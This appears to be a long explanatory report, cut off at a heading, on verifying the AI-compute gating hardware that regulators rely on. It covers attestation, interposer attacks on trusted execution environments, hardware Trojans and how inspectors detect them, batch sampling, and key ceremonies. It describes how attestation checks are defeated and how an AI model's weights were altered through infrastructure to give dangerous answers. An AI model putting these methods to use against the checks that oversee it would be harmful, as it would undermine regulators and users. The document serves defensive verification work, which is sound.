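An inventory can include only the parts that respond to requests. A passive implant reads signals on a wire without responding, so the inventory still matches the maker's list. The microcontroller inside the altered Ledger wallets worked this way. Trezor learned of a similar implant because a customer in Indonesia reported an extra circuit board in a wallet bought two months earlier, according to The Hacker News.

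Parts can also carry false identity data. A memory module, for example, stores its manufacturer, model and serial number in a small chip, and a counterfeiter can write the same details into another module. In the BadRAM attack, presented in 2025, researchers broke AMD's protection for customers' data in the cloud by making memory modules report a false size to the processor. AMD responded with firmware updates.

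Another weakness of the inventory program is that it runs on the computer under test. Starting the computer from a clean operating system prevents an altered one from falsifying the results. But the clean system still gets much of its information from the computer's firmware, and altered firmware could supply the expected serial numbers.

A part that holds its own factory key, like the Seagate drives, is much harder to imitate. But its signature authenticates only that part, so it can't show whether something else is connected to the same wires. Finding a silent implant requires physical inspection, such as X-ray imaging.

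### How a computer measures its firmware

A list of genuine parts does not tell the buyer what code they run. For that, the buyer needs the measurements that each piece of start-up software takes of the next. The TPM combines them in a register, using a hash function H:

new register = H(old register ‖ measurement)

The symbol ‖ means the TPM joins the two values end to end before hashing them. The register returns to a fixed value, usually zero, when the computer restarts. Between restarts, software can change it only through this formula.

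Real registers usually hold 256-bit values, but a simpler rule with small numbers shows how they work. Instead of computing a hash, the register multiplies its old value by 7, adds 3 times the new measurement, and keeps the last two digits. Suppose the approved measurements are 12 for the firmware, 45 for the boot loader (the program that starts the operating system) and 80 for the operating system. An attacker has altered the boot loader, so its measurement is 46.

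| Step | Approved computer | Altered boot loader |
|---|---|---|
| Computer restarts | 0 | 0 |
| Built-in code measures the firmware | 7 × 0 + 3 × 12 = **36** | 7 × 0 + 3 × 12 = **36** |
| Firmware measures the boot loader | 7 × 36 + 3 × 45 = 387 → **87** | 7 × 36 + 3 × 46 = 390 → **90** |
| Boot loader measures the operating system | 7 × 87 + 3 × 80 = 849 → **49** | 7 × 90 + 3 × 80 = 870 → **70** |

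The altered boot loader cannot undo its own measurement, because the firmware took it before the boot loader ran. But the boot loader controls the next measurement, so with the toy rule it could report 73 for the operating system instead of 80 and bring the register back to 49. A real hash function prevents this, because nobody knows a practical way to find a measurement that produces a chosen result.

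The built-in code that takes the first measurement is part of the root of trust, so nothing measures it. An attacker who altered that code could make it report 12 for any firmware, and the final register would still hold the correct value. Chip makers often build this code permanently into the processor.

### Getting a signed report

The verifier needs to know that the register's value came from the right TPM and is up to date. A signed report of register values is called a quote:

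1. The verifier sends a fresh random number.
2. The TPM signs a message containing that number and a hash of the selected registers, using its attestation key.
3. The computer sends the verifier the quote and a log of the individual measurements.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the random number.
5. The verifier applies the register formula to the measurements in the log and confirms that the result agrees with the quote.
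6. It compares each measurement in the log with its reference value.

The log shows the verifier which piece of software changed, while a register alone would show only that something had. The log does not need its own signature because, if someone edits an entry, the calculation in step 5 no longer gives the value that the TPM signed.

A correct quote shows which code the computer loaded, if the root of trust is sound and nobody else has the attestation key. It does not show that the code is free of flaws, or that nobody has altered it in memory since. An attacker who can control the wires between the processor and a separate TPM may also be able to send the TPM the approved measurements while the computer runs other code.

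### Where reference values come from

The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* describes attestation as depending on three things: the maker endorses the device's identity before shipping it, the device produces signed claims in a standard format, and the verifier checks those claims against a policy. That policy includes the reference values, so an attacker who can change them could make a quote from altered firmware pass.

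The maker is the obvious source of the expected values, since it knows which firmware it released. Ideally it would publish a signed list, and the buyer would have it before testing the device. For the Seagate drives, the company gave the values to the NIST project team, which built them into the checking tool. That was enough for a demonstration, but a buyer with many devices needs a list that the maker updates with every firmware release.

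Another option is a third-party database. Eclypsium's *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) advertises a collection of more than 15 million known good firmware images. Such a collection could reveal that one buyer's firmware differs from everyone else's. It would be less useful for a custom-built gate, whose firmware no other customer has.

A buyer could also measure a unit they believe is good and use the results as a reference, but this would miss any alteration that every unit shares.

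#### Rebuilding the firmware from source

A maker can publish an accurate reference value for firmware that an attacker has already altered. In an attack discovered in December 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' network management software, Orion, while the company was compiling it from source code into a program that computers can run. SolarWinds signed the result, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it. A customer who compared the update's hash with one from SolarWinds would have found that they matched.

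Reproducible builds address this problem. The maker publishes the source code, the exact compiler version and the settings, and removes anything that varies between builds, such as the compilation time. Anyone who follows the same instructions should then get a bit-for-bit identical file. If several independent groups obtain the same hash as the maker, an intruder who had access only to the maker's build computers could not have altered the firmware. The groups leave the maker's signature out of the comparison because they don't have the private key needed to reproduce it.

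This method does not detect malicious code in the published source, so somebody has to read the source as well. The compiler could also be malicious. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained how a compiler could insert a backdoor into the programs it compiles, including new versions of itself. If every group used that compiler, they would all get the same altered firmware. Building the compiler in several independent ways makes such a backdoor much harder to hide.

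Most makers of security hardware keep at least some of their firmware's source code secret, so buyers usually cannot rebuild the firmware themselves. A regulator has more bargaining power than an ordinary customer and could require access to the source code for a gate's firmware. That firmware would also be much easier to review if it were small.

### Questioning the other components

A TPM's measurements mostly cover the software that starts the main processor. A modern server also contains GPUs, network cards, drives and a management controller, each with its own processor and firmware. If the gate is inside a GPU, as in Forzani's design, the GPU's firmware matters most, and a quote covering only the main processor's start-up omits it.

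The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF, gives a server a common way to question these components:

1. The server and the component agree on a version of the protocol and on the cryptographic methods to use.
2. The component sends its certificates, and the server checks that they lead back to the maker's root certificate.
3. The server sends a random number, and the component signs it to prove that it holds its private key.
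4. The server requests measurements and sends another random number. The component returns hashes of its firmware and settings, with a signature that covers the random number.
5. The server compares the hashes with the reference values.

The two sides can also agree on encryption keys, so that a device inserted into the connection cannot read or change messages protected by those keys. Nvidia's H100 GPU uses SPDM to prove its state to its host computer.

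An attacker who controls the server could make it report that every component passed, so the buyer should supply the random number and check the signed answer on separate equipment, as with a TPM. A component's own firmware may also take some of its measurements, and altered firmware could report false ones. A DICE identity reduces this risk because altering the first layer of firmware changes the component's key.

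SPDM makes a false serial number less useful because the component must prove that it holds a key. But a passive implant does not take part in the protocol, and the server has no way to query it.

### Interposers that defeat attestation

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area with encrypted memory that even the computer's owner cannot read. Cloud companies sell this protection as confidential computing. A gate's software could run this way on an ordinary server, with a signed attestation as evidence that the right software is running.

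Three studies published in 2025 showed that an interposer, a device placed between the server's memory and its processor, could defeat this protection. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and then extended it in TEE.fail, while a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM.

| Study | Memory | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
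|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | About $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, with which they could sign false reports |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under $50 | Access to read and change protected memory on Intel processors, and false attestations on AMD ones |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Secrets from the newest Intel and AMD systems, including Intel attestation keys |

The costs for WireTap and Battering RAM come from Keysight (2025), an electronic test equipment company, and the cost for TEE.fail comes from SecurityWeek. Earlier research had put the price of equipment for such attacks at around $170,000, but the TEE.fail team used second-hand instruments and simple soldering tools.

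Each attack requires someone to open the server and install the interposer. That would be difficult for a remote hacker, but an operator could do it at any time, as could anyone who intercepted the server on its way to the buyer. A check at start-up may not help against Battering RAM, because the computer behaves normally until the interposer turns malicious, which its designers say happens later, "with just a flip of a switch" (The Hacker News, 2025).

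TEE.fail also affects AI hardware because, according to SecurityWeek, Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs relies on the protected environments that TEE.fail can break. A false report from the main processor could therefore undermine a verifier's confidence in the attached GPU, even if nobody had tampered with the GPU itself.

#### The vendors' replies

Intel (2025) replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption was never meant to withstand this kind of physical attack, and it did not plan to list the attacks in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. It recommended an optional integrity mode, available on its 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But the TEE.fail attack worked on both of those processor families. Intel maintained in its *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks are out of scope. AMD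 took the same view in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and planned no mitigations.

A complete fix would require new processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for reducing the risk from such attacks, traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the decision to use encryption that produces the same result each time the processor writes the same data to the same place in memory. Intel's older protection for personal computers varied the result with every write and resisted this kind of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. The paper concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is unrealistic as of 2026.

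Researchers have since found another attack of this type, called DDRop. It uses an interposer that costs under $200 and works against the main Intel and AMD systems for cloud servers, according to The Hacker News. DDRop exploits the processor's inability to confirm that the data it reads back is the latest version. Makers left out this freshness guarantee so that the protection could cover the large memories that cloud servers use.

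The alternative to new processors is to control physical access to existing ones. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse the machines it is responsible for, so that a verifier can reject an attestation from any other machine. Intel also suggests that platform owners identify the certificates they hold, to show which machines they control. This would help a cloud customer who trusts the cloud company to guard its buildings, but it would do little for a regulator who suspects that the operator itself has installed an interposer, unless somebody independent also controlled access to the machine.

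#### What a valid attestation leaves open

Such an interposer would pass most of the checks in this section. The memory modules are the originals, so their serial numbers match the platform certificate. The firmware is the approved version, so its measurements match the reference values. The attestation has a valid signature from a genuine key. These checks don't establish that the computer is physically intact. An attacker who has extracted the attestation key can also sign any report, even one for software running on a different computer.

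Some attacks do not require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026, cited in the primer *AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation keys of one generation of AMD server processors. A verifier who accepts attestations therefore has to keep track of new attacks and stop trusting the affected processor models.

Some signed reports are still useful despite these attacks. The interposers read or change data travelling between a processor and its memory, so they would not directly reveal a key that never leaves a TPM or HSM. This is a reason to build a gating device around a separate security chip in a tamper-responding enclosure rather than software in a protected area of an ordinary server. The buyer would still need to examine the connections between the gate and the hardware it controls, where an interposer could block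 a stop command or change a request.

Vendors design attestation for customers whose interests differ from a regulator's. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* for protected AI services makes the platform operator responsible for the physical servers and firmware updates. The operator is trusted to launch the service correctly, but not with unencrypted model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. That division is sensible for a company protecting its model from a cloud provider, but a regulator checking a gate would be relying on an operator that might want the gate to fail.

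### Altering an AI model through its infrastructure

In October 2026, Eclypsium published research on attacks that change an AI model's behavior through the computers that run it. The company's announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), describes Nvidia as a partner in the demonstration.

The Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two examples of altered models from Eclypsium's research. In one, the researchers remotely changed some of a model's weights and raised the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking medical care at once. Eclypsium reported that such an attack could take less than a minute and that users would notice nothing. It used Nvidia's platform but believes the same kinds of attack apply to other companies'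 hardware.

An attacker can tamper with a model without altering the GPU. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that Eclypsium considers the host computer the easiest target. Eclypsium's list of components that could affect a running model also includes memory controllers, management processors and input/output devices. The consequences could be less obvious than bad medical advice. For example, a model that writes software might start choosing unsafe components or weakening certificate checks.

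Eclypsium has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells tools that check firmware. It also announced in December 2025 that it had joined Nvidia's programme for start-ups. However, two independent hardware security experts endorsed the results, according to 何, and Nvidia did not dispute that the scenarios were possible. Nvidia replied that the industry already knew about them and that strong controls on memory access block this route. The remaining disagreement is about how often operators have those controls in place, and two demonstrations are not enough to settle it.

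A gate that decides which models may run might hash a model's weights before loading them and compare the result with a reference value. If an attacker changed the weights in memory after that check, the gate would not detect the change. The gate would have to hash the weights again while the model is running, or the buyer would have to verify every component that can write to the GPU's memory.

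## Inspecting boards and chips for hidden changes

Hardware with a silent implant can pass an identity check, match the maker's parts list and produce correct firmware measurements. Inspectors can find the implant only by examining the hardware itself. Methods range from weighing it on a cheap scale to imaging it with an electron microscope, and the most practical way to see individual logic cells destroys the chip.

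| Method | What it can show | Equipment cost | Time per unit | Does the unit survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing and looking | Added or substituted parts | Up to a few hundred dollars | Minutes | Yes, if the case opens without damage |
| X-ray of the board | Hidden parts, solder joints, wires inside chip packages | Tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars | Minutes to hours | Usually |
| Electrical comparison | Extra circuits that use power or delay signals | Thousands of dollars or more | Hours | Yes |
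| Infrared imaging | Memory blocks, and single gates on older chips | From about $180 | Minutes on an automated machine | Yes |
| Electron microscopy | Individual logic cells | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Days | No |

### Weighing, looking and X-raying

A buyer can weigh a unit in a minute and compare it with one known to be good. A jeweller's scale can register a small microcontroller, which weighs a few hundredths of a gram, so an implant with its own circuit board and modem might stand out in a pocket-sized hardware wallet. But ordinary differences in solder, glue and metal would hide the same implant in an HSM that weighs several kilograms. An attacker can also defeat the check by removing as much weight as they add.

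Factories mostly check by eye whether components are authentic, according to bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, a blog post by the hardware designer Andrew Huang. Inspectors look at the numbers etched on a chip and the finish of its package, because counterfeiters often get the font or the casing material wrong. A careful counterfeiter avoids both mistakes, and a correct label is weak evidence of what is inside. In bunniestudios' *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), Huang describes dissolving the casings of memory cards that all carried the same Kingston label and finding widely varying chips inside.

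Opening the case and comparing the board with photographs of a good one can reveal a crude implant, such as the extra circuit board that a Trezor customer noticed. This inspection will not reveal a part hidden under another chip or between the layers of the board. Opening a tamper-responding enclosure also erases the device's keys.

An inspector can use X-rays to see inside hardware without opening it. Electronics factories use them to check solder joints underneath chips, and the same kind of image can show an unexpected part inside a connector or beneath a shield. The inspector can overlay the image on one of a good unit to find differences. The image also shows the size of the silicon inside each package and the position of the wires attached to it, which may expose a substituted chip. However, silicon is nearly transparent to these X-rays, so a chip of the right size with altered circuits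 would look normal. Some HSMs have radiation sensors that erase their keys, so the buyer should ask the maker before scanning one.

A more powerful technique, X-ray ptychography, can map a chip's transistors without destroying the chip. It needs an X-ray source the size of a building, and according to Huang, it takes about three hours to image 20 cubic microns, a tiny fraction of a chip. The chip also has to travel to the laboratory and back, which gives someone another chance to alter or swap it.

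### Comparing electrical behaviour

Testers can also look for a Trojan by giving a chip inputs and checking its outputs. This works well against a Trojan that is always active, but most Trojan designs include a trigger. *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Jain, Zhou and Guin, 2021) distinguishes combinational Trojans, which are triggered by a particular combination of values, from sequential Trojans, which are triggered by a series of events, and analogue Trojans, which are triggered by a physical change such as a build-up of charge. If the trigger is a single 64-bit value, a tester trying a billion values a second would need almost 600 years to try them all.

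Even a dormant Trojan may use a little power or slow the signals around it. In 2007 researchers at IBM and Worcester Polytechnic Institute proposed measuring the power use of a group of chips, dismantling a few to confirm that they were clean, and using the measurements as a fingerprint for the rest. In simulations, the method detected Trojans a thousandth to a ten-thousandth the size of the main circuit.

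*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Trojan for specialised AI chips that adds as little as 0.01% to their area and power use, little enough for normal manufacturing differences to hide. *Side-Channel Hardware Trojan for Provably-Secure SCA-Protected Implementations* (Ghandali, Moos and colleagues, 2020) describes a Trojan that makes protected cryptographic circuits leak information only after someone triggers it, so measuring the leakage before then would not expose it.

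Electrical comparison is more promising for implants on a circuit board, because they are much larger than a few gates. For example, a buyer could put a hardware wallet in a room that blocks outside radio signals, create a dummy recovery phrase and listen for transmissions. This test might have caught the modem in the altered Ledger wallets, unless the implant waited before transmitting.

Chip factories test more thoroughly using a scan chain, which connects the chip's registers, the small stores that hold values between steps of a calculation, into a line. A tester loads a pattern into them, lets the logic run and reads out the result. Buyers can rarely repeat the test, because makers keep the patterns secret and often disable the chain permanently so that attackers can't use it to read the chip's data.

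A malicious chip could also detect a scan and imitate a clean chip. But this would require extra logic gates, which take up space that an inspector might be able to see.

### Infrared images through the back of a chip

Huang developed IRIS, a cheap way to look for such gates. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres, and ordinary camera sensors can still detect some of that light. An inspector who removes a camera's infrared filter and adds an infrared lamp can photograph the metal closest to the transistors through the back of the chip. The chip stays on its circuit board and keeps working. Huang did this with a modified $180 inspection camera. Commercial laser machines have better resolution but cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

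The method works only if the package leaves the back of the silicon exposed. Many phone chips are packaged this way, but chips sealed in moulded plastic are not.

Infrared light also cannot resolve details much smaller than a micrometre. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing technology with a length in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean smaller circuits. A typical logic gate on a 28-nanometre chip is about 0.8 micrometres tall, roughly half a pixel in some of Huang's first images. An inspector can see blocks of memory and judge how densely gates are packed in an area, but cannot follow the wiring in the upper layers.

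By 2024 Huang had built an automated machine that photographs a whole chip in minutes. On a 130-nanometre chip, it has a reasonable chance of counting every gate. On a 22-nanometre chip, Huang estimates that it can rule out additions of more than a couple of dozen flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. Flashbots calculates that recognising a 64-bit trigger takes more than 100 gates, so a Trojan with such a trigger may be large enough to affect the image.

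Huang proposes combining these images with a scan-chain test. The test should be complicated enough that a chip would need many extra gates to fake the results, and the image should be sharp enough to reveal an addition of that size. Nobody has yet proved how many extra gates a fake would need, and Huang describes the combined result as probabilistic.

#### Looking for hidden memory

In *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunniestudios, 2026), Huang applied infrared imaging to the Baochip-1x, a 22-nanometre chip whose source code is partly public. A secure computer may erase or hash all its known memory at start-up to make sure it contains no malicious code. But a designer could add a few kilobytes of memory that respond only to a secret sequence of values, and software and power measurements would probably miss them.

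Even the smallest memory block is large enough to see in an infrared image, so an inspector can count the blocks and compare the total with the source code. Huang did this for the Baochip-1x and found no extra blocks. The circuits that serve each column of a block are also visible, so an attacker could not easily widen a block without being noticed.

Individual memory rows are too small to see. Someone at the foundry who could customise the memory might add a row, but Huang expects an inspector to notice the change on an older chip and "probably" on a 22-nanometre one. Huang concludes that imaging reduces the possible hidden memory from several kilobytes to at most a few dozen bytes. That is still enough for a 32-byte cryptographic key, although the attacker would also have to hide the logic that copied and used it.

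The mesh or resin that protects the back of a chip also blocks infrared inspection, so someone has to photograph the chip before the maker encloses it. A buyer who receives a sealed HSM has to trust whoever took the photograph, and trust that nobody changed the chip between the photograph and the sealing of the case.

### Removing layers for an electron microscope

A scanning electron microscope can show much smaller features than infrared light can, but only on an exposed surface. *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, is the most detailed public test of this method. The researchers examined four chips from different generations. They ground away each chip's package, removed the silicon from the back with a chemical, and photographed the lowest layer. A chip's logic consists of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple operation,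 with filler cells in the gaps.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a test in which one team planted changes and a second team looked for them without knowing where they were. The first team could not alter the finished chips, so it altered the design files instead. This still tested whether the second team could find differences between a chip and its supposed design. The first team made ten changes at random positions in each design, adding four logic cells where there should have been filler and replacing six logic cells with different ones.

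Software divided the images into cells and compared them with the design. To find added logic, it searched the filler areas for vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots. To find replaced logic, it compared each cell with another that had the same label.

| Chip generation | Cells | Changes found | Changes missed | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 | 0 | 136 | About 34 hours |
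| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 | 0 | 6 | About 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 | 0 | 15 | About 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 | 3 | 360 | About 36 hours |

The software found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. The three changes it missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Dust and debris affected 161 cells, and according to Ruhr University Bochum, one speck or hair could cover a whole row on the 28-nanometre chip. The comparison itself took two to five hours per chip.

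These results show that a laboratory can check a small chip cell by cell. They are weaker evidence about how often such a check would miss a change, because each chip had only six replaced cells. Even where the software found all six, the true miss rate could be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level.

Larger chips would take much longer to image. Imaging slightly less than one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip took 36 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need about three and a half years to cover Nvidia's H100 GPU, which measures 814 square millimetres and has smaller features. Inspectors could share the work among many microscopes or use faster ones. *Practical Partial Hardware Reverse Engineering Analysis For Local Fault Injection* (Courbon, 2019) offers a cheaper process that images a single layer from the front of the chip.

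Petrie recommends dismantling a random sample of finished chips. If the gate is inside a GPU, an inspector who examined only the security blocks could miss a path around them elsewhere on the chip. A gate on a separate chip of only a few square millimetres would be much easier to inspect completely, although the buyer would still have to check its connections to the GPU.

### Changes that leave the image looking normal

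The planted changes in Puschner's experiment were at random positions, but a real attacker would choose changes that are hard to see. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) used the same images to test how well such an attacker could do.

They first built a model of each cell type by combining 50 examples, which averaged out dust and blurring. They then scored how closely the via positions matched in every pair of cell types with the same width but different functions, where 1 meant that all the vias matched. The 28-nanometre chip had five pairs that scored 1, the 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one each, and the best match on the 65-nanometre chip scored 0.97.

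In most of these pairs, one cell outputs the opposite of the other. For example, an inverter turns a 1 into a 0, while a buffer passes the 1 on, and some inverters and buffers looked identical on the 28-nanometre chip. The researchers call swapping a cell for its identical-looking opposite an "invisible inversion". To show the danger, they altered the layout of a small processor so that it treated every program as fully privileged. This took three swaps in the 65-nanometre version and two in the 28-nanometre version. They did not manufacture the altered processors.

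An inversion in a gating device could make it accept every licence. A buyer could catch this change by testing the device with an invalid licence, since the Trojan would always be active. A Trojan that activated only on a trigger would be harder to find in testing but would need many more altered cells.

#### Better software and better cell libraries

Dorschel's method also found all 24 replaced cells in the original experiment, including the three that Puschner's software had missed. False alarms about replaced cells fell from 136 to 30 on the 90-nanometre chip and from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip. But they rose from 11 to 16 on the 40-nanometre chip and from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65-nanometre chip, where the software mistook bright specks for vias. The researchers suggest using both methods together.

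An ordinary laptop took about a day to process the 28-nanometre images, and an analyst spent another two to four hours checking the cell models. In 2023 the team at Bochum had suggested that machine learning could find the changes it missed, but Dorschel's improvement came from averaging and geometry. Neither approach can distinguish two cells that look exactly the same in the images.

Chip designers can avoid that problem by not using cells that have a lookalike. For the 28-nanometre design, Dorschel's team excluded nine types of cell, which increased the chip's area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer match the cell that should be there. A buyer who commissions a custom gate can require these exclusions, but only at the design stage.

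#### Trojans in the doping

Transistors depend on dopants, small amounts of other elements that the factory adds to the silicon to control how it conducts. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker et al., 2013) showed that an attacker could change a circuit by altering only its dopants, for instance by making an inverter output a 1 whatever its input. The metal wiring and the shapes of the transistors stayed the same, so the altered circuit looked legitimate in an ordinary inspection.

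Researchers showed that an attacker could weaken a design derived from Intel's random number generator by fixing most of its internal values. This could reduce the uncertainty in each 128-bit output to, say, 32 bits. The numbers would still pass standard statistical tests for randomness, but anyone who knew the fixed values would have only about 4 billion possibilities to try. In a gating device, this could make a secret key easy to guess.

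Huang lists electron microscopy among the methods that miss dopant changes, while Flashbots says that destructive inspection can find them. Whether the changes show up depends on how the laboratory prepares and images the chip. Researchers showed in 2014 that an electron microscope can reveal differences in doping. Dorschel and colleagues accept this but expect that inspecting a whole chip this way would be expensive and difficult. A laboratory could focus on the most sensitive circuits, such as the random number generator, if it knew where they were.

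#### The A2 Trojan

In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan presented A2, a Trojan with an analogue trigger. It uses a tiny capacitor that gains a little charge each time a nearby wire switches. During normal use the charge leaks away. If the attacker runs a program that makes the wire switch often enough, the voltage reaches a threshold and the Trojan changes a bit in the processor, which gives the program full privileges. The researchers built a chip with the Trojan and showed that the attack worked.

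The A2 Trojan can be as small as a single logic gate, which is too small for Huang's infrared method to rule out on a modern chip. Ordinary tests are unlikely to trigger it because it responds to how often a wire switches rather than to a particular value. An electron microscope is more likely to reveal it because the Trojan adds to the chip's layout. Puschner's software found all 16 logic cells added in an experiment, but the experiment did not include A2.

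Most later defences have to be designed into the chip from the start. A 2018 design called R2D2 monitors important wires while the chip runs and raises an alarm if they switch abnormally. *T-TER* (2019) proposes routing the wiring so that tampering near critical wires leaves evidence. *TroLLoc* (2024) combines layout changes with logic that needs a key to work properly, to make it harder to insert a Trojan. A buyer can ask for such defences in a new gate but can't add them to a chip after delivery.

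### What dismantling a sample can establish

Electron microscopy destroys the chip, so the buyer cannot use it on the unit that will go into service. The buyer can only inspect other units from the same batch and hope they are representative.

Suppose 20 gates arrive and the buyer destroys five at random. If one of the 20 is altered, the chance that it is among the five is 5/20, or 25%. If four are altered, the buyer misses them all only when each of the five comes from the 16 clean units:

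16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18 × 13/17 × 12/16 ≈ 0.28

The buyer therefore finds at least one altered unit about 72% of the time.

These figures assume that inspection never makes a mistake. If the laboratory recognises an altered unit only half the time, they fall to 12.5% and about 43%. The lower figures still assume that each inspection succeeds or fails independently of the others. If the attacker used an invisible inversion, every unit would look normal in the images, and destroying more units would not help.

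Finding no changes in a sample of units does not show that the installed unit is unaltered. If one gate among 20 has been altered, a buyer who installs one at random has a 5% chance of choosing it. Destroying five for inspection first leaves that chance at 5%, because the altered gate has a 75% chance of being among the remaining 15 and then a 1-in-15 chance of being installed. Even if the buyer destroyed 19, the last gate would still have a 5% chance of being the altered one.

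Sampling helps more against an attacker who alters several units. With four altered gates, the chance of installing one is 20% without inspection, while the chance of drawing a clean sample and then installing an altered gate is 7.5%.

To learn more about the installed gate from the destroyed ones, the buyer can take infrared images and power measurements of all 20 gates before choosing which five to destroy. If those five turn out to be clean, their measurements become a trustworthy reference for the other 15. A gate that differs noticeably from them should not go into service. A Trojan too small to affect the measurements could still escape detection.

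#### Choosing after delivery

The choice of units to inspect must be unpredictable to anyone who could have altered the batch. A supplier who selects the units can provide clean ones. If the buyer announces the sample's serial numbers before shipment, an attacker can alter only the other units. A sample taken at the factory can't reveal tampering during shipment.

The buyer should wait until the whole batch has arrived, select the units for inspection at random, and only then choose the unit for service. The remaining units have to stay under guard until the laboratory finishes, which may take several days or weeks. Otherwise someone could alter a unit after learning that it was not selected for inspection.

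Other people also have to trust the laboratory. Flashbots points out that an inspector cannot easily prove which chip a set of microscope images came from, and the chip no longer exists to be checked. A dishonest laboratory could hide a Trojan or falsely accuse the manufacturer of inserting one. Sending units from the same sample to two independent laboratories reduces this risk, but two honest laboratories may still get different results if only some units are altered.

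### When the chip matches a bad design

If the foundry altered every unit in the same way, the inspector needs the original layout for comparison, which buyers seldom have. According to Flashbots, foundries keep their cell libraries secret and use confidentiality agreements to stop customers from publishing layouts based on those libraries.

Openly published libraries exist for older technology, such as 130 nanometres. Flashbots estimates that making the same chip at 130 instead of 28 nanometres can cost 20 times as much and make it five to ten times worse in power use or speed. This may be acceptable for a gate that only checks signatures, but not for an AI accelerator. Alternatively, the foundry could show the layout to a group of inspectors, who would publicly confirm that it matches the chip. Outsiders would then have to trust at least one inspector, and the foundry would probably want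 to choose the group.

The inspectors would also have to check that the layout matches the engineers' design code, because people review the code and not the millions of printed shapes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists matching a scanned chip to its design code as a problem that still needs research. Puschner's experiment only compared the chip with its layout.

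A perfect match at every stage would not show that the design itself is sound. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is free of backdoors, as does Dorschel's team. Neither team's method would have detected a weakness like the one in Crypto AG's machines, which matched their rigged designs.

People can also disagree about what counts as a backdoor. In 2012 two researchers in Britain reported that a secret key gave access to protected functions in the ProASIC3, a programmable chip sold for military use. They called this a backdoor. The maker, Microsemi, replied that the key related to an internal test facility that it disabled in the chips it shipped, and denied having designed any way around its customers' security. Comparing a chip with its layout could not have settled the dispute, because both sides were describing a function that the designers had put there.

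A gating device could have a similar test mode that restores a GPU's usage allowance without a licence. To find it, reviewers would need to read the design code and account for every way the allowance can change. They would also need to check the blocks the designer licensed from other companies. If one of those companies refuses to show its code, the buyer can have the block replaced or accept that nobody has tested the third claim for that part of the chip.

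## Commissioning ceremonies

An inspector's approval of an HSM offers little assurance if someone swaps the unit on its way to the server room or copies its keys as staff create them. Organisations that guard valuable keys therefore hold a commissioning ceremony, in which staff follow a written script to unpack the device, check it and create its keys in front of witnesses and cameras. A ceremony mainly supports two of the five claims: that the unit is the right one, and that only authorised people can use its keys.

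The best-documented ceremonies protect the root key-signing key (KSK) of the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. DNSSEC, the security extension of DNS, adds signatures to the answers. Each level of the system authenticates the keys of the level below, starting from the root zone, the list of top-level domains such as .org. The root KSK signs the keys that sign this list. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, store the public half of the KSK and trust it without further proof. A thief with the private half could forge DNS answers that resolvers would accept as genuine.

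ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps the private half of the root key signing key (KSK) in hardware security modules (HSMs) at two guarded sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Its IANA staff usually hold four ceremonies a year, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*.

### Replacing the Keyper

In April 2023 IANA learned that the maker of its Keyper PLUS HSMs was ending production and would offer no successor. The Keyper cannot export a private key to another company's HSM, so switching hardware required a new key. IANA had started introducing a different key, KSK-2023, on Keypers that month, but never put it into use. IANA had enough spare Keypers to continue for many years, but ICANN did not think it prudent to rely on devices the maker would stop supporting.

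IANA wanted an HSM that would fit in its existing safes and keep its keys for long periods without external power. The device also had to require a quorum, keep usage logs, support secure backups and come from a company likely to stay in business. IANA tested two candidates, the Thales Luna USB HSM 7 and a Utimaco card in an enclosure, and found both suitable. It chose the Luna for its built-in screen and its backups to a dedicated second HSM. The screen lets witnesses read the device's responses directly, although altered firmware could still display false ones.

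#### From Level 4 to Level 3

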